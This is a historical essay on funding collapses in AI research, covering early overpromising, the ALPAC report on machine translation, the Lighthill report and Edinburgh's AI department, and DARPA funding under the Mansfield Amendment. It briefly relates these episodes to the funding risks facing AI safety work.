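# The funding collapses of the AI winters, the cost of overpromising, and the exposure of AI safety funding

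## What an AI winter is, and what early AI researchers promised

An AI winter is a period when funding for and interest in artificial intelligence (AI) fall sharply. Historians agree that one began in the late 1980s but dispute whether there was an earlier one in the 1970s.

The usual explanation for AI winters is overpromising, which means telling funders or the public to expect earlier or more general results than the work can deliver. Overpromising explains a good deal, but research budgets also fall for reasons unrelated to the research, and officials who need to save money can use a missed forecast to justify cuts. Telling these causes apart also matters for AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some of its advocates argue for it from forecasts of very rapid progress, and they could lose funding in a similar way if those forecasts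 fail.

### A handful of laboratories and their patrons

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their colleagues stated the aim of the field in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) opens with their conjecture that every feature of intelligence could "be so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Most of the leading researchers pursued this aim by writing a problem as symbols, giving the computer logical rules for changing them, and having it search for a sequence of steps that reached the goal. This worked on small problems, but on larger ones the number of possible sequences grew so fast that the computer ran out of time and memory, a difficulty known as combinatorial explosion.

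The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the Dartmouth workshop, but a lasting research programme cost far more, and in the 1950s military agencies supplied about 80% of all federal money for research and development. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column for Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh gives three reasons why AI stayed so exposed to the decisions of a few officials. A handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and for decades they produced nothing with clear commercial potential, so they did not attract a wider range of sponsors.

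The main funder of AI research in the 1960s was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the US defence research agency renamed DARPA in 1972. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, and most of the money went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford. The National Science Foundation, the obvious civilian alternative, made few grants for computing research. ARPA held no formal competitive review and asked for no specific deliverables. This served the laboratories well while it lasted, but it meant that nobody had to agree in advance on what would count as failure. According to Haigh, the health of the field depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. The sums were small by the standards of Cold War computing, but a cut that barely affected the defence budget could still be disastrous for a laboratory.

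### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, who helped found the AI laboratory at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, made the boldest forecasts that can be firmly attributed to a leading researcher. In a 1957 talk he said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he made his best-known prediction, that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

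In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) points out that Simon's sentence comes from a passage about jobs. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting machines with human-level intelligence.

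That reading seems too generous. Comparative advantage depends on who is relatively better at a task. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) gives the standard example of someone who is better than a colleague at both management and secretarial work, but may still do best to leave the secretarial work to the colleague. By the same logic, people could keep their jobs even if machines could do everything. The context therefore softens Simon's prediction about what employers would do, but not his technical forecast. In another passage from 1960, which Haigh quotes, Simon made the technical claim without the economics, predicting that in "much less than 25 years" there would be the "technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations".

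Simon was not always addressing people who funded AI, so a famous forecast could be badly wrong without being a promise to a funder. One of his 1960 papers, which predicted what the economy would look like in 1985, appeared in a volume marking a business school's tenth anniversary. Langlois finds that its predictions about the division of labour between people and machines held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's predictions about AI research.

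### Minsky's three to eight years

The other prediction often quoted in histories of AI is less reliably sourced. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reported that Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, had told him "with quiet certitude" to expect a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke, and would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. According to Darrach, other researchers thought this a little hopeful and commonly said "give us 15 years".

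Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser collects the evidence. The historian Pamela McCorduck reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and Daniel Crevier, another historian of the field, writes that he vehemently denied the words as soon as he saw them in print. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". There are also reasons to distrust the whole article. It describes the robot rolling down a corridor, finding a ramp and pushing a block off a platform in front of Darrach. But Bert Raphael, one of the scientists on the project, told McCorduck that the laboratory was changing computers throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything. Darrach also misspelt the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

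This evidence doesn't quite prove that Minsky never said anything like it. Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anybody had a copy of the rebuttal, and in the 1997 interview Minsky was recalling events from a quarter of a century earlier. But the quotation is too poorly sourced for popular histories to rely on it as heavily as they do, and they don't need it, because Minsky published forecasts under his own name. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote, more definitely, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That deadline was much longer than eight years, but the field still missed it.

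Many researchers were more cautious than these men, and an official who asked around could have learned this. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50.

### How the winter got its name

By the early 1980s AI was booming again. This boom centered on expert systems, which are programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. Companies were rushing to set up AI groups. In 1984, at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas, a panel discussed whether the boom would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript.

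Drew McDermott of Yale, the moderator, opened by describing a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. He then sketched a worst case for five years ahead:

- Strategic Computing, the programme that DARPA had begun in 1983 to build machine intelligence for military use, collapses because its autonomous vehicles fail to roll.
- The Fifth Generation project, Japan's state-led effort to build parallel computers that reason by logic, goes nowhere, and the Japanese government gets out of computing.
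- Every start-up company fails.
- Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all the other large companies lose interest.
- A backlash makes it impossible to get money for anything connected with AI.
- Researchers hurriedly change the names of their projects to something else.

He said this condition was "called the 'AI Winter' by some". The name played on nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared soot from a nuclear war would cause. Someone had asked him whether nuclear winter meant that the funding for nuclear weapons had run out.

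The transcript shows that the scenario was Drew McDermott's, though some accounts credit the warning to Minsky and Roger Schank, or to Schank and John McDermott. Minsky was not on the panel. Drew McDermott thought neither the scenario nor a milder version of it was likely. He also did not claim to have invented the term, and his words "by some" suggest that it was already in use. In a later Communications of the ACM column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh judges that by the end of the decade the disaster was happening just as McDermott had described it.

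Schank, also of Yale, did expect trouble. He thought the press and the general public were irrelevant, and worried instead about large companies that had staffed AI groups with people who barely knew the subject. He expected those groups to disappoint, company presidents to complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and the research money to disappear. Schank also told the audience about his own earlier promises, saying "I haven't done them." Ten years before, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he could do it all in ten years.

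John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed the most celebrated expert system of the day, questioned everyone else's assumption that disappointed customers would withdraw. People might overestimate what AI systems could do, how easy they were to build, how often projects succeeded or how rarely the finished systems made mistakes. In each case, he argued, customers who discovered the truth would be better informed and would still have something useful, so he saw no reason for them to walk away. Ron Ohlander of DARPA was also fairly confident. He expected many failures and a shake-out among companies, but enough successes to keep the government paying.

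John McDermott's argument depends on the funder getting something useful and judging the work by its usefulness instead of by the original promise. Neither is guaranteed. Another panellist, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, brought up machine translation, an older field that American funders had abandoned, but he rejected the comparison. He thought machine translation had rested on too few ideas and that the AI of 1984 was sturdier.

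### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM publicly demonstrated a computer translating Russian into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and handled a few dozen sentences that its makers had chosen beforehand. Newspapers were delighted with the "bilingual machine". Léon Dostert, the linguist in charge at Georgetown, forecast that within five years, perhaps three, machines might well be translating several languages in important fields. For about a decade, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation funded machine translation research, mostly hoping to get Russian documents into English quickly.

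In April 1964 a joint group of the three agencies appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to look at the results. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. When Minsky offered on a 1961 panel to bet that an IBM computer of the time could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce had replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Two other members of the committee had worked on machine translation, become disillusioned and given it up.

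In *ALPAC*, a detailed reading of the committee's report, the machine translation historian John Hutchins (1996) shows that the report's conclusions depended heavily on a choice the committee made at the start. The members agreed that an agency could justify machine translation research either as good science relevant to its mission or as a practical way to save money or meet a need. They then judged it only on practical grounds.

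Machine translation did badly by that measure. Translators were not in short supply, since one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division took 109 days to deliver a document through its machine system, largely because of the editing and production that followed, while outside contractors took at least 65. Unedited output was cheaper to produce, but the committee assumed, based on tests it had commissioned, that people needed twice as long to read it. On that assumption, human translation was cheaper overall once a document had more than 20 readers, counting the value of their time. After eight years of work, Georgetown had resorted to human editors in 1962, and the edited translations cost more than ordinary human translation and took slightly longer. The committee's report, published in November 1966,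 concluded that "there is no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

Hutchins thinks the committee was right about the quality of the translations but not entirely fair in its argument. The committee printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration beside recent output and remarked that the older ones read better. But the 1954 program only had to translate sentences selected for it, while the newer systems, two of them still prototypes, were translating text that nobody had prepared for them. In a trial of editing machine output, eight translators found it harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six saw no difference. The main text of the report quoted at length a translator who found it harder. The committee also considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies reading Russian, which left out businesses that sold goods abroad.

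The usual figure for government spending on machine translation is uncertain. ALPAC put the total at about $20 million over ten years, including closely related subjects. That included $1.36 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania, which even then people did not consider directly related to machine translation, and large military grants that seem to have paid partly for computer equipment. Hutchins estimates that American research on machine translation received closer to $12 million to $13 million.

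Substantial US government funding disappeared for about twenty years after the ALPAC report, but the report was not the only cause. It seems to have publicly justified a retreat that had already begun. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown, the home of the famous demonstration, had received nothing after 1963. Two projects continued for years after the report, one at Wayne State University until 1972 and one at the University of Texas until 1975. The German company Siemens revived the Texas project in 1978.

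Machine translation's reputation fell more abruptly than its budget. Hutchins writes that for years afterwards an interest in the subject was "almost shameful". Pierce had seen that the damage might spread. In a statement accompanying the report, he asked for continued support for computational linguistics, the broader study of language by computer, and suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year across four or five centres. Work on translation continued in Europe and Japan while American research dealt mostly with English, and ARPA was funding machine translation again by the early 1990s. Specialists still remembered the report in 1984, the year of the Austin panel, when a conference on computational linguistics held a session titled "When is the next ALPAC report due?"

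A missed forecast, then, was only part of what happened to machine translation. A choice of yardstick mattered, and so did a surplus of human translators. Four questions help to separate such causes, and each of the later funding collapses calls for them again:

1. What did researchers promise, to whom, and by when? A remark in a magazine and a commitment to a funding agency are different things, and later histories often run them together.
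2. What had they delivered when the money stopped? Work can fall far short of a promise and still be worth what it cost.
3. What else moved the funder? Laws, wars and budget crises can end a programme, and so can the choice of who judges it.
4. What was lost, and for how long? Money can come back sooner than people or a good name, and the losses may fall on researchers who had promised nothing.

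## The Lighthill report and British AI, 1971 to 1983

AI research in Britain depended heavily on one public body, the Science Research Council (SRC). In 1971, its chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid dynamics, to assess the whole field, though he had never worked on AI. In his report, which the SRC published in early 1973, Lighthill dismissed the attempt to build general-purpose intelligent machines and doubted whether AI was a single subject at all. Funding for basic AI research in Britain soon became scarce and remained so for most of a decade. As with the ALPAC report on machine translation, much of the outcome depended on the standard used to judge the research, but a feud inside one university department and the price of American computers also contributed.

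### The quarrels at Edinburgh

Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, started a small AI group at Edinburgh University in 1963. Three years later the university set up a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, with the help of a large SRC grant. Michie held the grant jointly with Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had become interested in the brain, and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who studied perception. Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots, while his two partners wanted to use computers to understand how people think.

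The partnership went badly. *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007) says the founders disagreed about the nature and aims of AI research from the outset. Howe was there, and took over Gregory's group when Gregory left for Bristol in 1970. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), an article for the Royal Society, describes more ordinary grievances. Nobody was keen to take over the routine work of running the department from Gregory, and the groups competed for computer time. The university turned the department into a School of Artificial Intelligence under a steering committee and gave each group departmental status, but the senior staff kept quarrelling.

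The SRC had several reasons to want a review. Howe thinks it was reacting to the discord, which had become known in London. Bushell puts more weight on a worry that British AI was not delivering what its researchers had promised. Another reason was that Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main centres, both wanted expensive American computers. Edinburgh was pressing for the DEC-10, which most American AI researchers used. Lighthill himself gave the blander reason that the council was receiving more and more applications for AI research and needed a general view of the field.

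### The choice of reviewer

The historian Jon Agar, who has worked through Lighthill's and Michie's private papers, shows in *What is science for?* (2020) that the SRC steered this apparently independent report before Lighthill had begun it. Brian Flowers, the council's chairman, wrote to Lighthill in September 1971, and according to Bushell, who draws on Agar's paper, Lighthill received a fairly strong steer about what the council expected him to find.

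Flowers also knew roughly what kind of reviewer Lighthill would be. Agar argues that Lighthill, a former director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He had delayed one of his most important papers, on the noise made by moving air, for sixteen months to rewrite it for aircraft engine designers. In 1966 he and the industrialist Frank Jones, another advocate of applied science, had written a minority report for a panel reviewing the Culham Laboratory, Britain's centre for fusion research.

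The AI review took Lighthill 39 working days, for which he charged £491.40. He read the literature, wrote to researchers, visited Edinburgh, and listed about fifty people whose writings or comments had helped him. Michie later objected that the list was misleading. Five leading Americans were on it, including Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, but according to Michie, Lighthill had only read their work and never asked for their opinions.

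Lighthill acknowledged some of these limits. He called the report a "highly personal view" by a lay person, meant to help other lay people on the council before they turned to specialist advice. He made no costed recommendations, and the published version left out everything he had written about particular British projects. Popular accounts often miss this. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the historian Daniel Crevier as writing that the report called for "a virtual halt to all AI research in Britain". The published text contains no such call, and Lighthill praised much of the work that people called AI.

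### Why everything rested on the bridge

Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the report and the replies that the SRC printed with it. Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose and gave each kind of work a letter:

- **A, advanced automation.** Machines that replace people in a particular task, such as reading typed characters, assembling products, proving theorems or working out the structure of a chemical.
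- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system.** Computer models of the brain and mind, which researchers can check against the findings of neurobiology and psychology.
- **B, the bridge, or building robots.** Devices and programs that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job, usually in a small artificial world such as a chessboard or a table top with coloured blocks.

Lighthill argued that automation and brain modelling both had clear aims, but that automation was closer to control engineering, and brain modelling to biology and psychology, than either was to the other. Those two areas alone would give a funder no reason to treat them as one field. The case for a unified science of AI therefore depended on whether robot-building, which lay between them, supplied ideas to both. Lighthill judged that it did not, and he expected AI to split up over the next 25 years as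 its useful parts joined the fields that used them.

Ironically, Michie had drawn the field as a dumb-bell in a survey of computing he wrote for the SRC in the 1960s, with advanced automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar concludes that Lighthill's picture is so similar that it must have come from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

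The definitions also made it very hard for robot-building to get credit for a success, because a useful robot counted as automation and one that taught people something about the mind counted as brain modelling. Lighthill judged Terry Winograd's work at MIT in a similar way. Winograd had written a program that conversed in English about blocks on an imaginary table and carried out commands to stack them. Some AI researchers told Lighthill that the program had restored their faith in a unified field. He admired it greatly, but credited its main achievement to the psychology of language. He also pointed out that a large computer was only just able to keep up a slow conversation about a few blocks.

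Most of Lighthill's evidence was a list of disappointments. Speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies, handwriting recognition seemed out of reach, and the best chess programs played at the level of a decent county club player. Meanwhile, conventional engineers had built an automatic landing system for airliners that outperformed human pilots. He also found successes, including DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. But he thought it succeeded because its makers had built in detailed knowledge of chemistry, and concluded that programs worked well only when they contained a great deal of human knowledge about a narrow subject.

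### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause of these disappointments, the failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. Suppose, for example, that a program has ten possible moves at every step. It then faces 100 sequences of two moves, 1,000 of three, and 10^r of r moves. A computer that checks a million sequences a second can check every six-move sequence in one second, but it needs nearly three hours for ten moves and about 32 years for fifteen. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three moves further in the same time, which is why Lighthill said that the explosion rapidly cancelled out the gains from better machines.

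Giving a program more facts can make its task harder. If it has 100 facts and tries them in groups of three, there are 161,700 groups to try. With 1,000 facts, there are about 166 million.

The usual remedy was a heuristic, a rule of thumb for which options to ignore. If a good heuristic cuts the ten moves at each step to three, the fifteen-move search takes about 14 seconds instead of 32 years. This only postpones the problem, because a thirty-move search with three options at each step would still take more than six years. Lighthill also objected that people supplied the heuristics. In his view, the intelligence in a chess program belonged to the people who had written its rules for evaluating a position, and the computer added speed and reliability.

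### The letters about the 1980s and 2000

The most awkward evidence in the report came from scientists who believed in AI. Lighthill wrote that unnamed "able and respected scientists" had told him in letters that AI was another step in the general process of evolution. They also raised the possibility of an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge in the 1980s, and of machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence by 2000.

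Researchers had told him that they had once been naive about robots but now knew what was realistic. He accepted that this might be a reason to judge them by their achievements rather than their early hopes. But he argued that if people were still making such predictions in 1972, as these letters showed, it was wise to check how earlier ones had turned out. He contrasted the letters with the view, which he said most people who had studied the work shared, that nobody in the twentieth century would build a general system able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge.

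Lighthill was right about the dates, and his correspondents were wrong. He also refused to base any decision on speculation about the years after 2000. It is harder to know how typical the letters were. Lighthill wrote that the published claims had gone further than most researchers expected, and that their failure had embarrassed the majority. If so, part of the harm fell on people who had not made the promises.

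### The replies

The SRC published the report as a "paper symposium" with comments by four scientists. The longest came from Stuart Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, who said that B should stand for basic research. He argued that its aim was to discover what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they are useful or resemble a brain, and that Lighthill had given no reason why this was not a proper scientific question.

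Michie made the same point with an analogy suited to Lighthill, an expert on air flow. A robot, he wrote, was test equipment, like a wind tunnel. The science of aerodynamics connected aircraft engineering with the study of bird flight, and nobody would say that building wind tunnels did so. AI was trying to develop the equivalent science of intelligence, which was still at a primitive stage.

McCarthy, by then at Stanford, reviewed the symposium for the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1974. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, he complained that Lighthill's scheme had no place for what was, or should be, AI researchers' main activity, the study of information and problem-solving for their own sake. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors.

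This is the best of the objections, and it is sound. Lighthill assumed that the middle of the field existed to serve the two ends, and then faulted it for serving them poorly. But the objection shows only that a science of intelligence was a legitimate aim, not that researchers were making progress toward it. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who broadly agreed with Lighthill, recognized this. He asked whether there were any general principles to find and doubted that there were many, though he allowed that AI researchers had found at least one, the Hart–Nilsson–Raphael theorem. It gives conditions under which a search guided by an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal is certain to find the shortest route. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael worked at the Stanford Research Institute on Shakey, the wheeled robot that *Life* magazine had written up in 1970, and their method later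 became a standard way to plan routes. This counts against Lighthill, because a widely useful result came out of building a robot.

Sutherland and McCarthy both objected that the combinatorial explosion was already known. McCarthy wrote that AI researchers had recognised it from the beginning, and that heuristics were by definition devices for reducing it. This objection fairly corrects Lighthill's history but weakens his conclusion less. Sutherland admitted that nobody yet knew how to make a program create its own heuristics, and McCarthy admitted that some people had briefly been over-optimistic about general-purpose theorem provers.

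McCarthy was more convincing about aircraft. The landing system worked because radio signals gave it the aeroplane's exact position relative to a straight, clear runway. Landing on a dirt strip that might have cows or potholes on it would require AI techniques, though he conceded that these were not nearly ready.

Sutherland and Needham also disagreed about where AI's ideas had come from. Sutherland credited basic AI research with almost all the new ideas in the field, including programming languages that researchers elsewhere found useful. Needham replied that many of these ideas were older or had come from other places. One of Sutherland's "recent" insights was that a program cannot finish with grammar before it starts on meaning. Needham had first met this idea sixteen years earlier, when it was already not new. He thought machine translation had been a technological failure but not an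 intellectual one, and that AI researchers had borrowed from it without noticing. He considered "artificial intelligence" a pernicious label for such a mixed collection of activities, and wrote that refusing money to all of it would be as disastrous as giving it privileged access.

Longuet-Higgins mostly agreed with Lighthill, although he might have been expected to defend his own university. He thought AI was justified mainly by what it revealed about human thought, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for the work he valued. The only disagreement he stated was that Lighthill focused too much on the brain's hardware and too little on its software. He had some sympathy with Sutherland's version of category B, because the same general problems kept recurring in different parts of cognitive science.

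Sutherland probably did Edinburgh more harm than Longuet-Higgins did, because an official reading the symposium would have found that even the chief advocate of basic AI advised against a large investment in British work. Sutherland defended basic AI in principle, but he wrote that Britain had little first-class work of this kind, that much of it was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, and that spending a large sum such as £1 million immediately would not be profitable. He wanted the SRC to send young researchers to America, buy a machine that could run American programs, and support capable individuals for five to seven years. Michie called for a vigorous challenge to this verdict and referred readers to a report on his unit by Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute.

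In June 1973 the BBC filmed a public debate at the Royal Institution in London, in which Lighthill faced Michie, Gregory and McCarthy. American researchers wrote to Flowers in protest, including Nilsson and ten others, who signed a joint letter.

McCarthy's review is unusual among the replies because he also asked whether AI had deserved the attack. He complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works or what others can learn from it. He also said that researchers occasionally invented a general scheme for intelligence, believed it could handle any problem, and published predictions of what computers would do by certain dates. He wrote that it would be "a great relief" to everyone else in AI if they expressed their hopes more cautiously. McCarthy had been too optimistic himself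 when he bet £250 that chess programs would play much better by 1978, and he lost.

### What Edinburgh lost and kept

According to Chilton Computing, the report caused a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. The size of the funding cut is harder to establish, because neither Howe nor *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, by Williams, Galanos and Yang, gives the SRC's grants before and after 1973. The best available measure is the number of people Edinburgh employed.

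In 1974 a university committee under Norman Feather recommended that Edinburgh keep its AI research but reorganise it. The university replaced the School with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its first head was Bernard Meltzer, who worked on automated reasoning. Michie moved into a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex, where he worked on computer vision. By 1979 the new department had only four academic staff.

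That figure slightly overstates the loss, since two prominent members, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, had just moved to Edinburgh's computer science department. Others left the country. Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research later became central to modern AI, finished his Edinburgh doctorate after the report, could not find a job, and moved to the United States and then to Canada. Galanos connects this with the aftermath of the report but also notes that AI researchers themselves thought Hinton's approach eccentric, so the report was not the only cause.

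Robotics suffered most. Edinburgh's robot Freddy II could find the parts of a wooden toy model in a heap and assemble them, which was impressive for the time. Williams and colleagues date the project from 1973 to 1976, so it continued for a few years after the report, and some of its team later developed a programming language for assembly robots. But robotics is missing from Howe's list of the subjects that dominated the department's research over the next decade, which were automated reasoning, models of thinking, children's learning and the theory of computation.

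Some of this research was excellent. David Warren and his colleagues wrote a fast and reliable version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, for the DEC-10, the American machine that Michie had asked for. Their version influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project. Alan Bundy's group built a program that solved school mechanics problems stated in English. The department also began to teach undergraduates, and designed its own syllabus because there were hardly any such courses to copy. The teaching may have helped to repair relations inside the university. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, found that other departments had been hostile to Edinburgh's AI researchers because they got so much publicity and did so little teaching.

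### Why the money stopped

Inflated claims by AI researchers partly explain Lighthill's criticism of the field. He devoted the longest part of his report to past disappointments, and the letters about the 1980s gave him a reason to hold old promises against the field. But by his own account, researchers in automation and brain modelling had also promised too much, and the most notorious disappointments were in machine translation, which he classed as automation. He still wanted work in both areas to continue, so broken promises cannot explain why he turned against robot-building in particular.

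Agar's explanation, that Lighthill distrusted research without a practical problem to solve, accounts for more of the pattern. It fits the rest of Lighthill's career and his advice that automation researchers should work closely with engineers on particular industrial problems. But Lighthill also praised the study of the nervous system as knowledge pursued for its own sake, so he did not object to pure science as such. He seems to have wanted every project to have a check from outside AI, either an industry that would use the results or an experimental science that could show them to be wrong, and robots in toy worlds had neither.

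Lighthill may also have underrated how practical Michie was. Fleck describes Michie as fond of large projects with possible industrial uses. In 1969 Michie and Howe founded a company to sell POP-2, the department's programming language. Assembling objects from a heap of parts was close to the factory automation Lighthill recommended.

In his Communications of the ACM column on the 1970s, Haigh goes further than Agar, writing that the SRC commissioned the report "with the specific intent of justifying the withdrawal of funding" for Michie's laboratory. If that were true, the scientific argument would hardly have mattered. Some evidence supports this claim. The council knew about the feud and steered the reviewer, and Lighthill was plainly satisfied with what had happened to Michie. In a private letter of 1982, he wrote that the atmosphere his report created had allowed the university to let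 its main AI work proceed well "while Michie moved to the sidelines".

But satisfaction in 1982 does not prove there was a plan in 1971. Haigh's paragraph cites only Agar, whose summary makes the weaker claim of a "preliminary steer". The SRC was also divided. In 1972 a panel of its computing committee recommended special encouragement for AI research on machines, and the council gave Michie several pages of the symposium to attack the report. It is safer to say that the SRC had become doubtful about Edinburgh, and about an expensive request for American computers, and chose a reviewer likely to share its doubts. The inflated predictions made his verdict easier to defend.

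Michie never accepted the Lighthill report. In 1982 he wrote that it had stigmatised excellent work by talented young people as bad science, and that the destruction of the project was "an outrage".

### Alvey and Lighthill's answer

By then official opinion had changed. Expert systems were finding practical uses, and Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project. In September 1982 the SRC, renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a meeting to review research on what it called intelligent knowledge-based systems. The council accepted the findings, which became part of the Alvey Programme. The programme was launched in 1983 to bring government, companies and universities together on advanced computing. British researchers again had public money for AI, though often under a different name.

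Edinburgh recovered quickly. According to Howe, the Department of Artificial Intelligence used Alvey and related schemes to grow from 4 academic staff to 15. Robotics returned as one of its four main research areas, and in 1984 the university helped to launch a centre for speech technology with a large five-year Alvey grant. Michie, however, had accepted the university's offer of early retirement in 1982, and the next year he helped to found the Turing Institute in Glasgow.

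The change of policy raised the question of whether Lighthill had been wrong. In October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI research and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill had listed both men among those who helped him with his report, and Needham had sided with him in 1973.

Lighthill did not think his report had gone out of date. In November he wrote to John Kingman, the council's chairman, that the changes that followed it had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". He also complained about people who wanted AI to "dabble in the neurosciences", which were prospering, at the expense of British industry, which was not. Four years later he told *Machine Intelligence News* that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". Expert systems supported his claim because they stored detailed knowledge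 of a narrow subject, as he had said successful programs must. Prolog fits his account less well because it grew out of Edinburgh research on general methods of logical proof, an area where he had seen mostly disappointed hopes.

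## DARPA's cuts of the 1970s

The leading American AI laboratories seem to have kept most of their funding in the 1970s, though many researchers remember the decade as a time of cuts. DARPA did let a large speech programme end and moved money out of robotics, but the laboratories mainly lost the freedom to spend their funding without explaining what the military would gain. Popular histories attribute the cuts to the Mansfield Amendment, a law that restricted military spending on research, and to George Heilmeier, a DARPA director who wanted results the armed forces could use.

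### Money on trust

AI research at MIT started cheaply. In 1957 Minsky and McCarthy made a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded laboratory there, who gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine in return for supervising some of the laboratory's mathematics students. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, dates the shift to large-scale funding to 1962, when ARPA set up its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). ARPA soon funded Project MAC, an MIT project to let many people share one computer. Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives for that work. In 1965 IPTO gave Stanford enough extra money to upgrade its computers and start five large team projects. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon wrote that nothing like this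 "had been in our wildest imaginings".

The people giving and receiving the money knew each other well. J.C.R. Licklider, IPTO's first director, had taught at MIT and funded it generously. He went back there to run Project MAC, and later returned to IPTO for a second term. In his Communications of the ACM column on the 1970s, Haigh concedes that this looks too cosy by modern standards, but adds that the same methods produced time-sharing, computer graphics and the beginnings of the internet.

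Licklider's military argument for AI was that it was the key to better command-and-control systems, which officers use to follow events and direct their forces. But he defined the subject so broadly that, for the first 10 to 15 years, researchers at the main centres could largely ignore immediate applications. Minsky claimed that money from the Defense Department was less intellectually corrosive than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been.

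Only a few institutions received these terms. The National Research Council describes a two-tier system, with MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) at the top and nine other universities below them.

### The Mansfield Amendment

During the Vietnam War, many Americans worried that the military had too much influence over university science. Congress responded with a restriction named after Senator Mike Mansfield. The National Research Council dates the restriction to 1969, but Haigh writes that Congress passed it in 1973.

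The earlier date is right, because the restriction is section 203 of U.S. *Public Law 91-121*, which became law on 19 November 1969. It barred the Defense Department from spending the act's research money on any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

This strict version lasted less than a year. In October 1970 the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970) replaced it with a much weaker test, which let the Secretary of Defense approve any project that he thought had a "potential relationship" to military work. The same act called for more government spending on basic science, with a larger share going through the National Science Foundation. The part of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-155* (1973) that authorises military research contains no such restriction. Congress may have put one in another law that year, but the wording historians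 usually quote comes from 1969.

Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, what his amendment had done. GAO sent him *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* in June 1970. Defence officials had reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects, and the Army, Navy and Air Force had disqualified 434. The Navy dropped a 14-year study of preventing tooth decay, reasoning that most sailors did not serve for long. The Air Force rejected research on the migration of whistling swans, which was meant to help aircraft avoid them. The disqualified projects accounted for about 2% of the year's basic research funding, although many would probably have continued to receive money for years.

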